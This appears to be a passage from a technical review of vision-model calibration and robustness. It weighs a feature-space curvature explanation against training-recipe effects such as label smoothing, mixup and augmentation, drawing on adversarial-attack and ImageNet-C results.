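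This result follows partly from the method. The gradient at the original image both defines the first angle and starts the attack. A large angle means that this gradient soon stops being a good guide, so an attack that relies on it should do badly whether the nearest decision boundary is far away or just in another direction.

### The random jump

Kim and colleagues believe that the boundary is close and that the curved path misses it. To test this, they added random noise to the image, which they call a random jump, before computing the FGSM direction. The typical change per pixel value was 0.05 for Swin-T and 0.20 for ViT-B/16.

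After the jump, the features moved nearly straight from the first step, and most images reached a boundary with a much shorter movement than before. The movement was even shorter when the jump followed the FGSM direction computed at the noisy image. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that there is a boundary near the original image, and they use this to explain the transformers' low confidence.

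The size of the jump weakens this inference. For Swin-T, the jump is 25 to 50 times as large as the attacks in the previous experiment. For ViT-B/16, it is 100 to 200 times as large, or about 51 of the 255 steps between black and white. If an image originally needed a movement of 0.03 to reach a boundary, a jump of 0.05 already moves it farther than that. The main comparison includes only the distance that remains after the jump, so it shows that the noisy image is close to a boundary, but the clean image may not be.

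Noise also makes most classifiers less accurate, so it presumably brings images closer to a boundary in CNNs too. The comparison of distances covers only the two transformers, and without the same test on ResNet-50 it is hard to know how much of the shortening is due to curvature. The paper's example pictures are better evidence. The perturbation needed to change Swin-T's prediction in them was smaller and less visible with the jump than without it, but a few examples don't show how often this happens across the validation set.

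The distance to the boundary in feature space doesn't require a search at all. The last layer gives class $k$ the score $s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{z} + b_k$, so the boundary between two classes is flat. If the network predicts class $a$, the exact distance from the features to the nearest boundary is

$$\min_{k \neq a}\ \frac{s_a - s_k}{\|\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_k\|}.$$

The distances in the two clusters run from the starting point to where the path crossed a boundary, which can be much farther than the nearest point on a boundary. Anyone with the public weights could compute the exact shortest distance for both clusters and check whether images in the far one have a boundary nearby. This would test the claim about feature space, but there might still be no small change to the pixels that moves the features in the required direction.

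### Why self-attention can bend the path

Kim and colleagues trace the curvature partly to the mathematics of self-attention. A convolution is linear, so for an input $X$ and a change $P$,

$$\text{Conv}(X + P) = \text{Conv}(X) + \text{Conv}(P).$$

If $P$ grows steadily in one direction, the output moves in a straight line. ReLU bends the line only where a number crosses zero.

Self-attention first computes scores between patches. If the rows of $X$ are the patch vectors, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys, the scores are $A(X) = X W_q W_k^{\top} X^{\top}$. The input appears twice in this product, so a change to it produces extra terms:

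$$A(X + P) = A(X) + A(P) + X W_q W_k^{\top} P^{\top} + P W_q W_k^{\top} X^{\top}$$

The last two terms combine the image with the change, so the same change can affect different images differently. The softmax that turns scores into weights adds more nonlinearity.

These mixed terms do not bend the scores' path by themselves, however. Suppose that the image moves steadily in a direction $D$, so that $P = tD$ with $t$ increasing. Then

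$$A(X + tD) = A(X) + t\left(X W_q W_k^{\top} D^{\top} + D W_q W_k^{\top} X^{\top}\right) + t^2 A(D).$$

The mixed terms grow in proportion to $t$, so they move the scores in a straight line. Only the $t^2$ term bends the path of the scores, and it is very small when $t$ is small. The softmax adds more bending, as does multiplying the weights by values that also change with $t$. The algebra therefore shows that attention can bend a path, but not that it bends one sharply within a fraction of a brightness level.

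Kim and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the image with two patches of two numbers each, setting all the learned matrices to the identity. In example A the patch vectors are (0.20, 0.40) and (0.60, 0.80), and in example B they are (0.05, 0.70) and (0.90, 0.35). They then multiply the whole input by 2, 3 and 4. Working through the attention formula gives the following results for the first patch, with directions in degrees from the horizontal axis:

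| Input multiplied by | A: weight on itself | A: direction of output | B: weight on itself | B: direction of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 55.9° | 0.54 | 50.4° |
| 2 | 0.34 | 55.0° | 0.64 | 58.1° |
| 3 | 0.18 | 54.0° | 0.78 | 69.5° |
| 4 | 0.06 | 53.4° | 0.91 | 79.1° |

The attention weights shift by similar amounts in both examples, but the output turns by about 2.5 degrees in example A and 29 degrees in example B. The two patch vectors are only 10 degrees apart in A and 65 degrees apart in B, so shifting weight between them changes the output's direction much less in A.

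Quadrupling the input is a much larger change than the steps in the main experiment. If the input in example B grows by one percent, the output turns by only about 0.05 degrees. Real transformers have much larger scores and many layers, so they may bend a path far more quickly, but the example doesn't show that they do.

### Which layers add the turning?

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the first angle grows as an image passes through each layer. They averaged the result over the 50,000 validation images and then over all layers of the same kind. They used steps of 0.01, ten times as large as in the main experiment. The values below are in degrees, and a dash means the network has no such layer or the paper gives no value for it.

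| Layer | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | DeiT-Ti | ConvNeXt-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-attention | – | 40.3 | 43.7 | – |
| BatchNorm | 0 | – | – | – |
| LayerNorm | – | 22.5 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| ReLU | 18.9 | – | – | – |
| GELU | – | 43.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 |

BatchNorm adds no turning because, after training, it rescales every image with the same stored numbers. LayerNorm computes its rescaling from the current features, so the rescaling changes as the image moves. GELU, the smooth activation function, adds even more turning than self-attention.

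ConvNeXt-T has no self-attention, but it uses GELU and LayerNorm, and Kim and colleagues were surprised to find that it behaves like the transformers. It is underconfident, and images must move far in the FGSM direction before their predicted class changes. Kim and colleagues conclude that curvature depends on a network's particular components, not on whether it is a CNN or a transformer. The algebra of attention can't be the main explanation either, since a network without attention shows the same behaviour.

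The table is limited evidence of which component matters most, because a layer could add a lot of turning locally without affecting the final features much. ResNet-50 applies ReLU 49 times, so at 19 degrees each the angles would add up to more than 900 degrees. But an angle between two movements can't exceed 180 degrees, and ResNet-50's final features move almost straight. Something must straighten the path again, presumably the shortcuts that add each block's input back to its output. Training the same Swin-T with ReLU instead of GELU, or with BatchNorm instead of LayerNorm, would be a more direct test.

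### A hidden boundary or a distant one?

Researchers have long known that a network can seem robust to an adversarial attack only because the attack searches in the wrong directions. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) call this gradient masking in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. Small changes to the image would fool the network, but the gradient does not lead the attacker to them. Common remedies are to start the attack from a randomly shifted image, restart it several times, or use directions from another network.

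The random jump closely resembles a random start. The curved regions may therefore largely be gradient masking described in geometric terms, where the gradient at the original image points in a direction that soon becomes useless. Both descriptions could be correct. But if the boundary is nearby, the transformers are less robust to attacks than they seemed, which removes part of the contradiction that Kim and colleagues set out to resolve.

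Gradient masking doesn't require self-attention. Naseer and colleagues produced it in a ResNet-18 on the small images of CIFAR-10. They trained the network on images altered by random noise and a single FGSM step, and varied the label smoothing. Accuracy under a standard 20-step attack was zero without smoothing and about 75 percent with the heaviest smoothing, which gave the true class only a quarter of the target probability. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained on stronger, ten-step attacks.

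*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that label smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, because attacks with larger steps, restarts or different starting points defeat it. This may be relevant to Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, since ConvNeXt's training recipe includes label smoothing and Swin's is nearly the same. However, the usual amount of smoothing is much smaller than in the ResNet-18 experiment, and neither paper tested the networks that Kim and colleagues used.

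Self-attention can also mask gradients. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta (2024) found that in the later blocks of an ordinary ViT-B/16, the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores before the softmax could run into the hundreds. With a gap of 200, the second patch's weight is around $10^{-87}$ of the first's. This is too small for the usual number format, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient through that weight vanishes too.

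They corrected for this by shrinking the scores before computing the attack. For an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 61.1 to 58.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0 to 27.0 percent on CIFAR-100. Masking had inflated the measured robustness by about three points, but most of the measured robustness was real. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) also reports that in pretrained vision transformers, gradients through the attention weights are often much smaller than gradients through the values. Attacks designed to change the attention weights were more effective against ViT and DeiT.

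This kind of masking is different from curvature. When one patch has nearly all the weight, a small change to the image doesn't change the weights, so no gradient passes through them. Attention is then almost linear, and the features move in a nearly straight line. Kim and colleagues found that the features turn sharply, so saturated attention probably doesn't fully explain their results, though it may have weakened their attacks.

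Stronger attacks don't remove the transformers' advantage completely. Bai and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. When the attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.001, DeiT-S classified 22.1 percent of images correctly and ResNet-50 17.8 percent, though their accuracy on clean images was almost equal. At 4/255, roughly 16 times the size, both networks got every image wrong. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found plain ViTs and hybrid models more robust than CNNs, including under attacks adapted to the defence in use. Transformers may therefore have some real advantage against very small changes.

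### Adversarial training on equal terms

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial images, with changes of up to 4/255. Training DeiT-S failed at first because heavy augmentation combined with adversarial changes made the images too hard, and the network reached only about 4 percent accuracy under a weak attack. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised that accuracy to about 44 percent. ResNet-50 trained successfully with its own recipe but was less robust than DeiT-S until they replaced its ReLU with GELU.

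| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 100-step attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

With the same activation function, the CNN and the transformer were equally robust. Their training recipes differed because heavy augmentation and the AdamW optimiser made ResNet-50's adversarial training unstable. Still, the result is good evidence that self-attention gives no advantage against attacks when each network is adversarially trained in a way that suits it.

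Bai and colleagues attribute this result to ReLU's abrupt change at zero, which they say weakens adversarial training. The result could also support the curvature account, since GELU adds the most turning of any layer in the component table, but measurements of curvature in adversarially trained networks favour Bai and colleagues' explanation. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) computed the same kind of turning angle between successive frames of natural videos. In ordinarily trained classifiers, both CNNs and ViTs, the final features turned more sharply than the raw pixels. Adversarial training made the features straighter in both kinds of network. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, straighter features correlated with higher accuracy under attack.

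If curvature were a general source of robustness, adversarial training should have increased it, but adversarially trained networks straightened their representations of videos. These results don't rule out the sharp turning that Kim and colleagues found very close to an image, because successive video frames differ by far more than a thousandth in pixel value. Harrington and colleagues also tested several models built for robustness to corruption, and none straightened videos the way adversarially trained networks did. Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness seem to affect a network's features differently.

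Bai and colleagues also tested an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over at most a tenth of the image, instead of making faint changes across all of it. DeiT-S classified 47.7 percent of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7 percent. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1 percent, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4 percent. DeiT-S's 28-point lead therefore came from augmentation rather than architecture. CutMix pastes part of one training image over another, which helps a model learn to ignore pasted patches.

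Architecture still mattered on ImageNet-C, where DeiT-S did about three points better than a ResNet with similar clean accuracy and identical training. An explanation of how transformers resist attacks therefore doesn't necessarily apply to corruption.

### From attacks to noise and fog

Kim and colleagues present curvature as the reason transformers are robust to corruption, but their robustness experiments all use adversarial directions. They do not report whether images in curved regions are more likely to keep their correct class under noise, blur or fog. One could check this by recording the first turning angle of every clean validation image, then comparing accuracy on ImageNet-C between images with large and small angles but similar confidence.

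There are reasons to doubt that curvature would predict much about robustness to corruption. Fog and JPEG compression don't follow the classifier's gradient, so a misleading gradient can't protect against them. The curved regions are also small. The features turn mostly in the early steps, which change pixel values by a few thousandths, and a jump of 0.05 carries Swin-T's features out of the curved region. Most visible corruption presumably changes an image by more than that. By Kim and colleagues' account, a badly corrupted image should then be in the straight region near a boundary, where transformers should be fragile.

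One defence of this account is that Swin-T's features also follow a curved path when an image moves in a random direction, so noise might keep them near their starting point instead of moving them towards a boundary. But this would help on ImageNet-C only if the path kept curving over much larger changes, and the measured paths straighten out.

Swin-T's results on corrupted images also fit the account poorly. In the experiments by Wang, Bai and colleagues, it did no better on ImageNet-C than some ResNet-style CNNs, and clearly worse than ConvNeXt-T, which Kim and colleagues group with the transformers. Nobody measured the curvature of those ResNet-style CNNs in the same experiments, so the comparison isn't decisive. But if curvature were a major source of corruption robustness, one would expect Swin-T, the main example of a curved network, to do better.

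### Does a nearby boundary lower confidence?

Even if transformers have decision boundaries close to the images, this alone would not make them underconfident. In feature space, as in a linear classifier, confidence depends on the last layer's weights as well as the distance to the boundary.

An image's distance from the decision boundary in pixel space determines confidence even less. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified no images correctly. Every image that it classifies correctly without the attack must therefore lie within a change of about 0.016 per pixel value of a boundary, less than a third of the jump that Kim and colleagues used for Swin-T. If nearby boundaries caused underconfidence, ResNet-50s with this kind of ordinary training should be underconfident too, but they are overconfident.

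Underconfidence concentrated in the curved regions would support this account. One could test for it by computing the signed calibration error separately for images with small and large turning angles. If Swin-T were equally underconfident in both groups, curvature would be an unlikely cause.

Some indirect evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained a Swin-T for 300 epochs and recorded the loss of 10,000 training images every ten epochs. For images that ended up with large turning angles, the loss hardly fell after the first 30 epochs, and the angles tended to grow during training. The researchers describe these images as trapped in curved regions. A loss that stays high means the network never gives the true class a high probability, so this could connect curvature to low confidence.

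The curves and the stalled loss could equally have a common cause, such as some images being hard to learn. Training on smoothed or blended labels also discourages very high confidence, whatever the shape of the feature space, and Kim and colleagues leave the effect of training recipes to future work. Their results for the smallest transformer, DeiT-Ti, suggest that this effect is large. When it learned from a CNN teacher, it was overconfident instead of underconfident, although its self-attention and GELU layers each added only 5 to 6 degrees less turning than without the teacher.

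## Does the training recipe explain both the confidence and the robustness?

The training recipe probably explains most of the difference in confidence between the networks that Kim and colleagues compared, and part of the difference in robustness. The two underconfident transformers were trained on softened labels, which discourage high confidence, and on much more heavily altered images than the two overconfident CNNs, which were trained on ordinary labels. The recipe doesn't explain why transformers still do somewhat better on ImageNet-C than ResNets with the same training, or why some model families stay better calibrated than others after temperature scaling.

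On this account, low confidence and robustness have separate causes. Soft targets, which give the true class less than full probability, lower confidence, while strong augmentation raises accuracy on corrupted images. Transformers overfit ImageNet without strong regularisation, so researchers usually trained them with both methods, but trained the older CNNs with neither. Low confidence and robustness would then appear together in transformers even if neither affected the other, and reconciling them would not require a curved representation space.

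### How soft targets lower confidence

An ordinary training target gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *CalibrateMix*, blame such targets for much of the overconfidence of modern networks, since they leave no room for uncertainty even when an image is ambiguous. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. For an image of class $y$, the target for class $k$ is

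$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the true class gets 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001. An ordinary target rewards the network for pushing the true class's logit ever further ahead. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when that logit is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$ above the rest, and a larger lead makes the loss worse.

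A ceiling of 0.90 would not by itself make a network underconfident if the network is right only 81 percent of the time. But smoothing lowers moderate confidence too. Suppose that, among images that look alike to the network, a share $\pi$ belongs to the class it predicts. Their smoothed targets for that class average $(1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon/K$, so a network that learns its targets perfectly will report this number as its confidence, although it is right with probability $\pi$. Averaged over all images,

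$$\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence} = \varepsilon\left(\text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For an accuracy of 81 percent and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the network should be underconfident by about 8 points. The formula is only a rough guide, because real networks also memorise some of their training images, which raises their confidence on new images.

Mixup softens the targets differently. It draws a proportion $\lambda$ at random and blends two training images and their labels:

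$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to area. If 70 percent of the picture shows a dog and 30 percent a cat, the dog's target is 0.70, or 0.63 with label smoothing. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how even the split tends to be. The larger share averages about 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.2$, about 0.77 at 0.8, and 0.75 at 1, where every proportion is equally likely.

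Mixup's effect on ordinary photographs is harder to predict than label smoothing's. A network can often distinguish blended images from ordinary ones, so in principle it could learn to give uncertain predictions for blends and fully confident ones for everything else. Early results were mixed. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that label smoothing noticeably reduced both calibration error and overconfidence on ImageNet in a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101. Mixup calibrated the ResNeXt-101 better than label smoothing did, but did not have the same advantage on the ResNet-50.

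### The recipes of the compared checkpoints

Kim and colleagues used the first version of PyTorch's ImageNet weights for all their pretrained networks except DeiT, which came from its own repository. According to PyTorch's *Training references*, the developers publish the scripts they use to train the released weights. The exact settings are in PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts*, so anyone can check how those networks were trained. The table also includes a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, which Kim and colleagues did not test. Positive signed errors mean underconfidence.

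| Checkpoint | Passes through the data | Label smoothing | Mixup α | CutMix α | Signed calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 90 | None | None | None | −4.09% |
| MobileNetV2 | 300 | None | None | None | −2.84% |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +4.59% |
| Swin-T | 300 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +6.19% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 600 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Underconfident |
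| ResNet-50, newer weights | 600 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Not measured by Kim and colleagues |

The two overconfident CNNs were trained with hard labels and without automatic augmentation, which applies randomly chosen distortions. The three underconfident networks were trained with automatic augmentation, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. Training length is a less likely explanation for the difference in confidence, because MobileNetV2 trained for as many passes over the data as ViT-B/16 and Swin-T and was still overconfident.

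The sizes of the calibration differences also fit the training-recipe explanation. ViT-B/16's signed error is 8.7 points higher than ResNet-50's, and Swin-T's is 10.3 points higher. Label smoothing alone should account for about eight points. If smoothing multiplied every confidence of the older ResNet-50 by 0.9, the model's average confidence would fall from about 80 to 72 percent. Its accuracy is 76 percent, so it would then be about as underconfident as ViT-B/16.

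ConvNeXt-T is a CNN, so its underconfidence is evidence against self-attention as the cause. But it doesn't help distinguish between the recipe and the curvature account, because ConvNeXt, like the transformers, uses the GELU and LayerNorm layers that Kim and colleagues link to curvature. A better test is a network trained with the new recipe but built with older components in place of those layers.

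### Old and new weights for the same ResNet

PyTorch has released such a network. *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes how retraining ResNet-50 with a new recipe, without changing the architecture, raised its accuracy from 76.13 to 80.86 percent. The new recipe uses a different learning-rate schedule, far longer training, stronger augmentation, soft targets, averaging of the weights over the course of training, and smaller image crops during training.

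The developers added the ingredients one at a time and, for most steps, kept the best of three runs. Longer training raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix added 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 points, together about 0.7 points of the 4.7-point total gain. The developers warn that this sequence simplifies what they did, and that the gain from longer training depends on the augmentation already in place. Still, the soft targets these three methods produce could change a network's average confidence a great deal while hardly changing its accuracy.

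The post gives accuracy for both versions of ResNet-50 but not confidence, so it does not show whether the new one is underconfident. The developers also retrained the larger ResNet-152 with the same recipe, and it reached 82.3 percent accuracy. When Ziomek and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 from PyTorch's library, it had an ECE of 13.2 percent on clean images and was almost certainly underconfident. A ResNet-152 trained with the old recipe would presumably be overconfident, as ResNet-50 was, so they probably used the newer weights. If so, a network with ReLU, BatchNorm and no attention was more underconfident than either transformer in the table.

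### Changing only the label smoothing

The most direct evidence about soft targets comes from an experiment in which Minderer and colleagues varied only the label smoothing of EfficientNet-B4, a CNN. Judging by the temperature each version needed, more smoothing lowered confidence. ResNets behaved similarly, so changing only the targets also makes a CNN with the classic components less confident.

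The version trained without label smoothing was the best calibrated after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues conclude from this that label smoothing affects confidence much as an untuned temperature would. They recommend training without it and correcting the confidence afterwards.

They also use this experiment to explain why EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study with label smoothing, was also the only strongly underconfident one. This match alone is weak evidence, because NoisyStudent also differs from the other families in learning partly from labels predicted by another network. But learning from predicted labels does not generally make a network underconfident. Rahman and colleagues examined two such methods, FixMatch and FlexMatch, which treat a network's own confident predictions as hard labels. On CIFAR-100, predictions with more than 90 percent confidence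 were right less than 65 percent of the time.

The ViTs studied by Minderer and colleagues were trained without label smoothing and were not strongly underconfident, whereas PyTorch's ViT-B/16 was trained with it and was underconfident. The models also differ in their pretraining data, but they share an architecture, so self-attention alone cannot explain why PyTorch's model was underconfident.

### A transformer with a CNN as its teacher

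DeiT-Ti changed in the reverse direction, from underconfident to overconfident, when it was trained with a CNN teacher. The CNN-taught version was also less robust, in that a smaller step in the adversarial direction changed its prediction.

Kim and colleagues list this as an effect of distillation on curvature. The training targets could explain the confidence more simply. In the form of distillation that Touvron and colleagues adopted for DeiT, half of the loss uses the teacher's top class as the label, with no smoothing, so the student gets a single-class target even for a blended image. This removes much of the pressure towards low confidence without changing the attention layers.

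Harder targets do not explain the loss of robustness as easily. That loss is in robustness to adversarial changes, and Kim and colleagues did not test the student on noise or fog. Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 teacher raised DeiT-S's error on ImageNet-C by only 1.3 points. A CNN teacher may turn a transformer's underconfidence into overconfidence while only slightly reducing its resistance to common corruptions, though nobody has measured both in the same network.

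### Augmentation, confidence and corruption

The second part of the recipe explanation is that augmentation makes networks robust. Bai and colleagues closed more than half of ResNet-50's gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-C by changing its training recipe. Their best version used mixup and random distortions but not CutMix. Mixup both alters the images and softens the labels, so this result does not show which change helped.

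*InstructMixup* (2026) separates augmentation from soft targets by editing patches of a training image while keeping the original hard label. On ImageNet, this lowered the error on clean images by 2.5 percent compared with the baseline and improved results under Gaussian noise by 5.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, the method had an ECE of 2.8 percent, the lowest among the mixing methods compared. Augmentation can therefore improve resistance to noise without soft targets. It may also improve calibration without them, but the paper measures noise and calibration on different datasets, and results for one type of noise are weak evidence about fog or blur.

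Confidence can also change while robustness stays the same. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) starts with three mixup methods and adds a step that trains the network against the worst small shift in its training data. The network is always the same small ResNet. These are the results for NoisyMix, a version of mixup that also adds noise:

| Test images | ECE with NoisyMix | ECE with the extra step | Change in accuracy |
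| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.76% | 7.77% | +0.25 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 21.88% | 12.95% | −0.14 points |

Across all three methods and both datasets, accuracy on corrupted images changed by at most 1.5 points. In the same paper, blending the images more strongly could make calibration much worse, but it did not consistently raise or lower accuracy on corrupted images. If soft targets explained both calibration and robustness, the two should have changed together.

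Mixup's effect on calibration depends on how confident a network would have been without it. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) compares hard labels with mixup and with RegMixup, which trains on the original images as well as the blends. These are its results on CIFAR-100, with the ECE after temperature scaling in brackets:

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | ResNet-101 accuracy | ResNet-101 ECE |
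| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 77.8% | 13.6% (2.9%) | 77.5% | 12.9% (2.6%) |
| Mixup | 78.5% | 8.7% (2.1%) | 78.7% | 8.9% (3.7%) |
| RegMixup | 76.8% | 5.5% (2.0%) | 76.9% | 4.2% (1.4%) |

Most of the differences disappear after scaling, as expected if the training methods mainly set the overall level of confidence. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised the ResNet-101's ECE from 3.6 percent with hard labels to 6.9 percent, even though accuracy rose by a point. Mixup may have made a slightly overconfident network underconfident, but the figures can't confirm this because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

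### Overfitting as a cause of overconfidence

Soft targets explain why some networks are underconfident, but not why others with hard labels are well calibrated, such as the ViTs that Minderer and colleagues tested. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose that this depends on overfitting. They split calibration error into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

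In the experiments, networks were nearly always well calibrated on their own training images, so the first part was close to zero. The second part was never larger than the difference between the error rates on test and training images. A network with similar error rates on new and training images should therefore be well calibrated, whatever its architecture.

In one experiment, a small ViT was trained on 10,000 synthetic images to tell cars from trucks. For roughly the first 1,000 batches, its ECE stayed below 5 percent while its test error was still above 20 percent. Then it began to memorise the training images, its training error fell below its test error, and it became overconfident. The same limit held for ResNets, MLP-Mixers and several other architectures.

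This would explain why more data and heavier augmentation often improve calibration, since both make memorising harder. However, the limit works in only one direction, so a network that overfits badly may still be well calibrated. The experiments also used hard labels and no augmentation, and the first part of the argument fails with label smoothing. A network that has learned its smoothed targets perfectly classifies nearly every training image correctly but with only 90 percent confidence, so it is underconfident even on the images it has memorised. A plausible account of the networks in this debate is that overfitting raises confidence above accuracy, soft targets lower confidence, and the larger effect determines whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

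### The same fine-tuning for four networks

The biomedical experiments by Hekler and colleagues come closer to comparing architectures on equal terms. The researchers started with ImageNet weights for a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a BEiT, and fine-tuned all four on each medical dataset in the same two stages. They first replaced the final layer and trained only that, then trained the whole network with smaller learning rates for the early layers.

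After this fine-tuning, the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer fell as it had on corrupted ImageNet images, so training clearly affects this behaviour. Hekler and colleagues emphasise pretraining, but the result is weaker evidence for its role in particular, because fine-tuning also changed the labels and the number of classes.

The last stage of training may matter more than earlier stages. Vishniakov and colleagues found in preliminary tests that self-supervised networks, which first learn without labels, behaved much like supervised ones, so they left the self-supervised networks out of their main comparison. They suggest that the final round of supervised training on ImageNet could explain the similarity.

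The biomedical results also provide evidence against the training recipe as the explanation. On all four datasets, the two CNNs were better calibrated than the two transformers, although all four networks went through the same fine-tuning procedure. This does not prove that architecture was responsible, because the networks had different pretraining and the researchers chose some settings separately for each. But an explanation based only on the fine-tuning procedure would not have predicted the difference. Hekler and colleagues say that they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation, which would take large new training runs.

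### Where the recipe falls short

The training recipe doesn't account for a gap of about three points on corrupted images between DeiT and ResNets of similar clean accuracy. Wang, Bai and colleagues closed a similar gap by changing the CNNs' architecture while keeping DeiT's recipe, so the recipe can't fully explain robustness.

The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on BiT's calibration, so it does not explain the remaining differences in calibration either. With every pretraining dataset, BiT did better than SimCLR and worse than ViT and MLP-Mixer on accuracy and calibration considered together.

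A larger survey seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite-image study of the same name), Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 public models. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were generally better calibrated than their counterparts trained on ImageNet alone, and they kept a larger share of their accuracy under corruption, as Carrell and colleagues would predict. But two public checkpoints of one architecture often differ in more than their data, so for BiT the controlled experiments by Minderer and colleagues are better evidence. Their results may not hold for other networks, and the experiments test the quantity of data, not the softness of the targets.

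Soft targets cannot explain why ViT was better calibrated than BiT after temperature scaling, because neither family was trained with label smoothing and scaling removes most of the general overconfidence or underconfidence that soft targets produce. They also cannot explain why ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer on ImageNet-C, since that difference remained after scaling too. Other parts of the recipe could still be responsible, since nobody trained these families in the same way. The EfficientNet-B4 experiment also showed that temperature scaling does not remove all of the recipe's effects.

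A simple account based on soft training targets does not fit all the measurements of ConvNeXt-B. If the model was fine-tuned with label smoothing of 0.1, it should be underconfident by about 8.6 points at an accuracy of 86 percent. Hekler and colleagues reported a calibration error of 9.4 percent, which is close to that, but Vishniakov and colleagues measured 2.5 percent and Pinto and colleagues 2.9 percent, which are much too low. Soft targets seem to predict the direction of a network's calibration error well but its size poorly.

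## How can confidence be used and corrected on degraded images?

A correction fitted on clean images can make a network's confidence less reliable on badly corrupted ones, especially if the network was underconfident before the correction. Newer methods, which give each image its own temperature or learn from unlabelled corrupted images, usually lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but the evidence for transformers on ImageNet-C is limited. Catching errors also depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee.

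### Why a correction fitted on clean images can backfire

Hekler and colleagues fitted four correction methods on clean ImageNet images and applied them unchanged to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling had removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images. All four methods still helped the newer networks at severities 1 and 2. The benefit shrank under heavier corruption, and all four methods made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by up to 3.4 points at severities 4 and 5.

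The earlier formula for drift shows why. The signed error at severity $s$ is the initial underconfidence $g_0$ minus the drift $d_s$. A perfect correction on clean images sets $g_0$ to zero. If the drift stays the same, the signed error becomes $-d_s$, so the correction helps only as long as

$$d_s < \frac{g_0}{2}.$$

Correcting a network that starts nine points underconfident therefore helps until the drift reaches 4.5 points. Beyond that, the network would be better calibrated without the correction, because its original underconfidence would counteract the drift. In an overconfident network, the drift adds to the existing error, so lowering its confidence should help at every severity, even if it does not help enough.

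Results on real photographs mostly fit this account. The corrections improved ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident, on both ImageNetV2 and the much harder ImageNet-A. They improved ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2 but made it worse on ImageNet-A, and they made EVA worse on both. They hardly changed Swin on any dataset.

The drift may also grow after the correction. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises moderate confidence more than high confidence. With two classes, a temperature of 0.7 raises 0.95 to 0.985 and 0.75 to 0.83. Corrupted images receive moderate confidence more often than clean ones, so the same temperature can raise their average confidence more.

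More flexible corrections do not solve this. Isotonic regression and splines, which can adjust each range of confidence differently, beat temperature scaling on clean images, but their advantage shrank as severity rose. On ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling worked better. The more flexible methods had presumably fitted details of the clean images that no longer applied.

### Giving each image its own temperature

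One remedy is to fit the correction on degraded images. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) describes an earlier method that did this by adding various amounts of Gaussian noise to the validation images. The method worked well under some distribution shift but worsened calibration on clean images, so a single setting cannot suit both.

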